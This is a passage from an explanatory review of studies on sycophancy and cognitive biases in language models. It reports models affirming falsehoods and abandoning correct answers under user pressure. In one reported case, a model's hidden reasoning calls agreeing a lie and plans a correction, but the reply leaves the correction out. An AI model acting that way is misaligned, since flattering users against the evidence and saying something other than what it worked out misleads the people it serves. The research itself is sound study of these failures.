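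The critics have a good explanation for the basic shift. Unlike a single-letter answer about latitude, an essay about Putin makes many claims about him, and a reader might reasonably rate him differently after reading it. The effect of choice is harder to explain this way, because the model wrote an essay in both conditions. However, offering a choice changes the prompt and may also change what the model writes. Researchers could separate these effects by pasting in the same essay every time and varying only its stated author and whether that author had a choice.

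### Fifty repetitions of a falsehood

Users may also repeat themselves. To test this, Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona wrote 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", and sent each one to seven models 50 times in a row within a single conversation. Their study appeared in Scientific Reports in 2026, and Hedrih (2026) describes it in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*.

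GPT-3.5 affirmed the falsehoods in 12.3% of its replies, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 3.1%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0.08% (four of 5,000). The other models stayed below 1.5%. GPT-3.5 accepted three of the 100 statements the first time and 18 the fiftieth time. It sometimes switched between accepting and rejecting the same statement. These rates may overstate agreement, because the researchers also counted replies that rejected the falsehood but introduced another significant one.

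Repetition affects people too. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino found that people rated plausible statements as more likely to be true if they had seen them before. GPT-3.5's gradual shift resembles this illusory truth effect, but the oscillation is less familiar, and the model's shift lasts only as long as the conversation. When the researchers started a new conversation with each model and presented the falsehoods it had affirmed, four of the seven models corrected all of them, according to the University of Arizona's announcement. Claude corrected none of its four, but four is too few to say much about how well it corrects itself.

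### Twenty-five turns of argument

A persistent user would probably change tactics rather than repeat the same sentence 50 times. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a mistaken user who answered each reply with a new argument, for up to 25 turns. Half of the 200 opening questions assumed a false belief and half a stereotype. The study counted a model as having collapsed if it asserted the false belief or stereotype as a general truth. The table shows the share of conversations in which the model had collapsed by turns 5 and 25.

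| Model | False facts: turn 5 → 25 | Stereotypes: turn 5 → 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% → 97% | 41% → 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% → 92% | 30% → 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% → 74% | 9% → 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% → 65% | 0% → 20% |

The figures for false facts include the 2% to 8% of conversations in which the model didn't state the correct position even at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, including its own, and agreed with a human annotator on 88 of 100 decisions.

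These rates are far higher than those in the Arizona study, partly because the two studies count different things. A model that affirmed each falsehood once in 50 replies would score 2% by the Arizona method and 100% by the other method. The rates also depend on how the user applies pressure. When Tang and colleagues replaced the adaptive user with a fixed script, DeepSeek's collapse rate on false facts at turn 5 fell from 50% to 20%. Emotional appeals weakened a model's position 44.3% of the time, compared with 21.6% for plain disagreement, though the simulated user chose when to try each tactic.

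In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but gave in at turn 12. Its written reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a planned correction, but the reply left it out. Among turns with visible reasoning where models gave in on false facts, the reasoning still contained the correct position 83% of the time for Gemini and DeepSeek and 50% of the time for Claude.

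People also agree outwardly with things they don't believe. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged the length of lines after hearing a group give an obviously wrong answer. They went along with the group about a third of the time, but much less often if they could write their answers privately. DeepSeek's reply to the user similarly differed from what it had worked out. But Asch's participants often feared standing out, and the reasoning traces don't show that a model has any comparable motive.

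### Training to please, or treating text as evidence

Sycophancy means giving way to a user's opinion or pressure against the evidence. One explanation is that post-training rewards it. Raters tend to prefer agreement, as they do confident wording, and training makes the preferred replies more probable. Another is that models treat anything in the context window as evidence. In pretraining, earlier text is usually a good guide to what comes next, so mentioning an answer makes the model more likely to give it, even if raters have no preference for agreement.

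Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested both by comparing models before and after post-training. They measured how far the model's own answer was ahead of a rival answer, in log-probability, and how much of that lead a suggestion removed:

push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

A model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original answer's lead. A lead of 3 means that the original answer is about 20 times as probable as the suggested one. A push of 2 would not change that answer, but it would change one with a lead of 1. A model that rarely changes its answers may therefore be as easy to influence as one that often does, but start with larger leads. Post-training increased the leads by a factor of about two to twenty.

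When the prompt suggested an answer before the models had replied, all the pretrained models moved towards it, and they moved more if the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Even the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't endorse any answer, had at least half the effect of a professor saying that the answer was B. People-pleasing can't explain this, because these models had not yet been through post-training.

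The results were different when the user objected after the model had answered. When the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept correct answers, while post-trained ones often gave them up. Even among the fifth of answers they held most firmly, the released models abandoned between 6% and 52%. If the user named another answer instead, most post-trained models switched nearly as readily from firmly held answers as from weak ones, so they do not seem to be weighing evidence.

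Ratings can't be the only cause, though. In one family, Tülu-3, the tendency to give in was strongest after training on example conversations and fell after training on preferences. A model could learn to give in from the examples alone if the assistant in them usually apologises and changes its answer after an objection. Objections may also follow mistakes more often than correct answers. An objection would then be a useful sign of error, and the two explanations would partly overlap.

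Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 saved versions of models from 30 training histories. They planted a moral verdict in the assistant's turn and then had the user disagree. In most histories, models already gave in before post-training. Post-training then increased this tendency in some histories and reduced it in others. In OLMo-3 7B, the extra reversals caused by an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, after the developers added data containing instructions to a late stage of pretraining.

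This partly conflicts with Yao and colleagues' finding that pretrained models largely kept their answers. The two studies used different models and questions, and Huang and Cai planted the answers instead of letting the models choose. If developers now put instruction data into pretraining, pretrained models no longer cleanly show how a model behaves before it learns to be an assistant.

Huang and Zhang's results also suggest that yielding to an opposing opinion and yielding to a challenge are separate tendencies. In free replies, how much a model moved when a user stated an opposing opinion was almost unrelated to how much it moved when a user merely challenged the answer (the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.01). For example, GPT-5 mini's reversal rate was 38 percentage points higher after a fairly confident opposing opinion than with no such message, but only five points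 higher after a mild challenge.

Changing an answer under pressure can also be the right response. On arithmetic questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its working in 15% of replies without pressure and in 70% to 91% under most kinds of polite pressure, and when it did, it was usually right. Claude Haiku 4.5 often switched without any visible calculation, and when a user stated an opposing opinion, it abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) likewise found that challenges with no new information made models drop right answers but not fix wrong ones. Simply counting changed answers does not distinguish Sonnet's corrections from Haiku's giving in to pressure.

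Both causes seem to contribute, but neither fully explains Gemma's results. If Gemma gave too much weight to all text in its context, supporting advice should also have moved it much too far, but it barely did. Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy, too, would exaggerate the effect of both supporting and opposing advice. A learned habit of backing down after an objection fits the difference between the two better, though the adviser in their experiment was another model, not the user. They suggest running the experiment on models not trained on human ratings.

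A model can reduce unwanted influence in a way a person can't, by consulting a copy of itself that lacks the biasing information. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) let two models do this, withholding from the copy information such as which side of a dispute the user was on. The models mostly adopted the copy's decision, which brought their judgments in line with those of a model that never had the information. Using this method to protect an answer under challenge would require hiding both the first answer and the objection from the copy, since hiding only the answer made Gemma more likely to abandon it.

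## Do the biases fade as models improve?

The wording of the classic problems in the psychology of judgment is enough to lead many people to a wrong answer. Models have made many of the same errors, even without a user objecting to their answers. The competing explanations for these errors differ on whether better models will still make them. If models copy the errors from human writing, models that imitate it better should still make them, but if the errors come from weak reasoning, they should disappear as reasoning improves.

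### Trick questions from GPT-3 to GPT-4

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) tested OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4 on 150 new problems of three kinds, each with a tempting wrong answer. 500 people also answered a few of the problems each. In an example of one kind, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. Many people say the camera costs 40 cents, but the right answer is 20 cents, which makes the potato $1.20. The table separates the tempting wrong answer from other wrong answers.

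| | Right | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3, a smaller version (curie) | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3, the largest version (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

The early models mostly failed to understand the problems. The largest GPT-3 understood them well enough to make the error they were designed to provoke, and made it more often than people did. The error then nearly disappeared within a few months.

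Writing out the steps explains part of the change, since 97% of ChatGPT's replies with GPT-3.5 included written steps. When the researchers told davinci-003 to use algebra, it gave the tempting wrong answer to 29% of the problems instead of 80%, but it still got only 28% right. GPT-4, however, got 88% right even when it was told not to give any explanation.

Another of their experiments shows how a model might do well without much reasoning. In one kind of problem, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the model has to say when the cave was half full. The answer is always one day less than the total. After seven solved examples, davinci-003's accuracy on these problems rose from 12% to 92%. A model can learn to subtract one without reasoning about doubling, so changing the numbers and animals doesn't make a puzzle unfamiliar if the training text contains enough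 puzzles of the same form.

### Better beliefs, more human preferences

Unlike the camera problem, a choice between gambles has no right answer, so economists check whether a person's choices are consistent. Suppose someone receives $1,000 and must then choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. Most people take the $500. If they instead receive $2,000 and must choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000, most people gamble. Yet both choices are between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000.

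Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked twelve models this and five other questions about preferences, along with ten about beliefs. The preference questions included tests of loss aversion, dislike of unknown odds and impatience, and the belief questions included the Linda problem, the gambler's fallacy and anchoring. The researchers chose three models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (a large model, a smaller one of the same generation and a predecessor) and asked each question 100 times.

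An answer counted as rational if it followed the laws of probability or expected utility theory, which weighs the value of each possible final sum of money by its probability. It counted as human-like if it matched the usual human mistake. For each large model, the table shows how many questions got mostly human-like answers and how many got mostly rational ones.

| Model | Human-like preferences | Rational beliefs |
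|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 of 6 | 8 of 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 of 6 | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 of 6 | 10 of 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 of 6 | 5 of 10 |

Newer models answered belief questions more rationally than their predecessors, but their preferences were more human-like and less rational. Among the predecessors, Claude 2 gave human-like answers to only one preference question, and Gemini 1.0 Pro got only two belief questions right. Across the four companies, the newer large models were 41 percentage points more likely than their predecessors to answer rationally on beliefs and 23 points less likely to do so on preferences. Larger models differed from smaller ones in the same two ways, though the difference in preferences could be due to chance.

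Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings makes a model's preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power improve its beliefs, but they did not test either idea. The certainty effect grew after post-training in GPT-3, T5 and Mistral 7B, which gives the first idea some support.

Familiarity with textbook discussions of these problems could also produce both trends. Textbooks that discuss the Linda problem explain the right answer, while those that discuss gambles mainly report what people choose. A model that had learned its textbooks better would then answer the Linda problem more accurately and choose between gambles more as people do.

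One or two questions are also a small sample for measuring any bias. Three of the four large models passed the question on overestimating one's own score, yet much newer models still overestimate their success on hard tasks.

### Charts that no textbook contains

Bini and colleagues also used two tasks with unfamiliar material. In the first, the models looked at a chart of 40 numbers and forecast the next ones. A program had generated the numbers with the rule

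xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where ε is random and ρ sets how much of each value carries over to the next. If μ is 0, ρ is 0.2 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast is 10. Someone who takes ρ to be 0.6 will forecast 30. People make this kind of error, especially when ρ is low, and so did the smaller models. The large ones were nearly right about the next value, but made the human error when they forecast five steps ahead. Telling them the form of the rule made their short forecasts worse, whereas similar information makes no difference to people.

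In the second task, the models saw the price charts of 1,000 real shares and decided how much to invest in each. People invest more when the eye-catching parts of a chart show gains. The large models came closer to this pattern than the smaller ones, but the published estimates imply that only Claude 3 Opus invested more in such shares. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro invested slightly less in them, and their smaller versions less still. These results weakly support the claim that models' preferences become more human with size.

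Attempts to correct the biases had little success. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor who follows expected utility theory raised the share of rational answers by about four percentage points on questions about preferences and three on questions about beliefs. Telling it to think like an ordinary retail investor lowered the share on preferences by about four points. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility to the first instruction brought no further improvement.

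Giving a model a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings lowered rational answers by 29 points and raised human-like ones by 20 on three questions about gambles, even though the summary ended with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described. Bini and colleagues attribute this to too much information. But Yechiam and Tarabeih also found that a paper's abstract could make a model more loss averse, so describing a human error may be enough to make a model repeat it.

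### GPT-5 and the odds in Ohio

The error in the Linda problem also occurs when people judge real events. If someone gives Donald Trump a 55% chance of winning Ohio and a 90% chance of winning Missouri, his chance of winning both can't exceed 55%. An answer of 60% for winning both would be higher than his chance in Ohio, and 95% would be higher than his chance in either state. His chance of winning at least one can't be below 90%.

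Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, compared GPT-5 with 553 Americans who had each given 78 such probabilities shortly before the 2020 election. The researchers ran the model once for each participant, telling it to be a person of the same age, gender, education and state. To imitate human memory, they let it see only its instructions and the last seven questions and answers.

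| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Both" rated likelier than one of its parts | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of these errors that exceeded both parts | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| "Either" rated less likely than one of its parts | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Share of these errors that fell below both parts | 39.9% | 0.5% |
| Average error in the sum of the two candidates' chances in a state | 24.8 points | 0.004 points |

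GPT-5's remaining errors also differed in pattern from people's. People's tendency to make the "both" error was unrelated to their tendency to make the "either" error (a correlation of 0.03), but in GPT-5 the correlation was 0.97. This suggests that the two errors share a single cause in GPT-5, although Imannezhad and colleagues warn that the high correlation may partly reflect how few errors the model made.

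GPT-5 was told to answer as if it did not know who won the 2020 election, but it may have known. The researchers therefore ran 100 sessions about the 2028 election with unnamed candidates, and the error rates fell further, to 12.9% and 14.7%. These results favour the view that weak reasoning causes the errors, because the prompt asked the model to answer as a particular American, which should have encouraged human mistakes, and because forecasts for pairs of states are much less familiar than the Linda problem.

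### Famous problems in disguise

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) report in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* that models from early 2026 no longer make the errors that earlier studies found on classic tests. The researchers suspected that the models recognised the tests, so they wrote or reworded 20 probability problems in which intuition misleads. They also took 50 ordinary exercises from a university textbook. Models from eight companies attempted all 70 problems, with and without reasoning.

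The models averaged 96% accuracy on the textbook exercises and 59% on the counterintuitive problems, though the latter needed only elementary methods. Reasoning helped considerably, and ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning got the best score on the counterintuitive problems, 84%. The models were nearly perfect on a set of famous paradoxes in their original wording, but performance fell by more than 20% on average when the researchers changed the story and kept the mathematics.

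One problem changes the Monty Hall game so that the famous answer is wrong. Three doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a "golden sheep". The contestant wants the golden sheep because a billionaire will pay a fortune to recover it. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, randomly opens one of the other doors that has a sheep behind it, and the contestant sees that it is the ordinary sheep.

If the contestant's door hides the golden sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, the host had a choice of two sheep and would reveal the ordinary one half the time. The contestant's door can't hide the ordinary sheep, since it is now in view. The chance of already having the golden sheep is therefore

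(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3

and the contestant should stay. Several models recommended switching, as in the original game. They seem to have recognised the problem and recalled the answer without checking that it still applied.

So success on a famous problem is poor evidence of good judgment. It is harder to estimate how much familiarity inflates scores. Disguising a puzzle can also make it harder to follow, and without human participants, nobody can tell how much of the drop in scores comes from that. But some of the stronger models recognized the puzzles despite the disguise, which would make the drop understate the effect of familiarity. Familiarity can't explain all of the models' success, since ChatGPT 5.4 scored 84% on problems designed to prevent recognition.

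The models were also easy to mislead. Accuracy fell by 11% when the prompt included a wrong answer as the user's opinion. It fell by 34% when the researchers supported that answer with a mistaken argument from another model, and reasoning did not clearly help. A model may be able to solve a problem alone but still miss the flaw in a plausible solution.

### Moral choices on which models are more biased than people

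Most people judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models such as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models either gave advice or answered as a participant. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. When an action would break a moral rule but do more good than harm, they usually favoured doing nothing, more strongly than people did.

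A second study found that every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no". For example, a model might say no when a nurse asks whether to report a colleague's mistake, and no again when the nurse asks whether to keep quiet, which reverses its advice. People did not show this bias. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that when the dilemmas were more natural, the models still showed both biases and people showed neither.

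Faithful imitation would make models about as biased as people, so something must be strengthening the omission bias. Always choosing the most probable answer could do this, since it exaggerates any majority view in human writing. Post-training that encourages caution might contribute too. It could also explain the preference for "no", which has no matching human bias for models to copy.

Studies of this kind are open to doubt. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral judgments could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views did not hold up. The omission bias is more convincing than most such findings because it appeared across several models, prompts and sets of dilemmas. However, the models date from 2024, and newer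 ones may differ.

### Having a bias and predicting it

A model could lose a bias and still know that people have it, just as a psychologist can answer the Linda problem correctly and still predict that most people will get it wrong. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) tested how well models predict people's biased choices.

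While chatting with a chatbot, 1,648 people made choices in classic decision problems that test for framing effects and status quo bias, a preference for whatever is already in place. Some participants had just answered easy questions about their tastes, while others had done arithmetic and memorised details. Across six problems and two kinds of chat, people showed a clear bias in six of the 12 combinations. The researchers then gave models each person's demographic details and conversation, and had them answer as that person.

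With minimal instructions, GPT-4.1's answers showed a bias, or the lack of one, in line with people's in 9 of the 12 cases. GPT-5's did so in only four, whereas a model with no biases would have matched people in six. GPT-5 must therefore have shown a bias in at least two cases where people did not, so being too rational to imitate people can't fully explain its poor match.

GPT-4.1 did not mimic people accurately either. In one case, a message about the environment slightly shifted people's choice between driving and public transport, with an effect size of 0.23, compared with 2.2 for GPT-4.1. When prompted to be highly susceptible to biases, the model showed them in 11 of the 12 cases. Replacing what people had said in the chat with random text hardly changed its accuracy in predicting individual choices, so it was probably not learning much about each person.

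The experiment can't fully distinguish a model that has a bias from one that predicts the bias in people. The prompt told the model that it was a participant in a study, so a model with human-like biases could score well just by giving its own answers. A cleaner test would ask a model for its own choice and, in a new conversation, for the percentage of people who would choose each option. Researchers who hope to replace human participants with models may find that a newer model is a worse substitute.

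### Longer reasoning and the models of late 2026

If the errors come from hasty judgment, a model that reasons for longer should make fewer of them. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The 30 management scenarios came from a benchmark that Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025) had introduced in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. Each scenario has two versions that differ only in something irrelevant, such as an anchor, and the model answers on a numbered scale. The bias score is

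s = k × (mean with the trigger − mean without it) / (n − 1)

where *n* is the number of points on the scale and *k* is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means movement in the human direction. If an anchor raises the average answer from 5 to 7 on an 11-point scale, the score is 0.2.

Reasoning models were no less biased than their non-reasoning counterparts, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce bias in any model. But the range of reasoning lengths was limited. When allowed 8,192 tokens, Claude used 620 on average and GPT-5.1 used 118, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of much longer reasoning.

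Anchoring was the only bias that ran in the same direction as in people. On framing, all seven models moved the opposite way. Loss aversion, confirmation bias and sticking with a failing project were also reversed, though less reliably. We wouldn't expect a reversal if the models were copying people or reasoning badly in the way people do. The models may have recognised the manipulation and overcorrected for it, but Kraishan's scores aren't enough to confirm this. A model with reversed biases would do well on a test that counted only human mistakes, even though irrelevant details would still change its decisions. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make the general point in their title, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

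Anchoring persisted in Kraishan's scenarios, but GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro never showed it in tests by Bini and colleagues. Memorization may explain the difference, because their question came from a famous 1974 paper, while Kraishan's scenarios had no answers that a model could have memorized. Adding an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five of the relevant scenarios, although five are too few to rule out chance.

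In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested models from autumn 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. People's estimates often improve when they average several guesses, because some of the errors cancel out. Jhang asked the models for five weighted estimates instead of one, on problems about anchoring, hindsight, base rates, conjunctions and default options. Of the 45 predictions Jhang made in advance, 11 held. Only one effect was large enough to matter by the study's own standard, and it was an increase in error in the open model gpt-oss-120b. The five estimates come from a single reply, so they probably share the same mistake.

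In a later part of the study, asking for weights widened the gap between answers to two equivalent framings of a question by 3.9 percentage points. Errors involving base rates were easier to reduce. If 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people, a positive result means only an 8.3% chance of disease. People often guess far higher. When the prompt told models to work through the calculation in a few steps, their errors on such problems came close to zero, but Jhang warns that the framing of a question can still affect a model whose arithmetic is nearly perfect.
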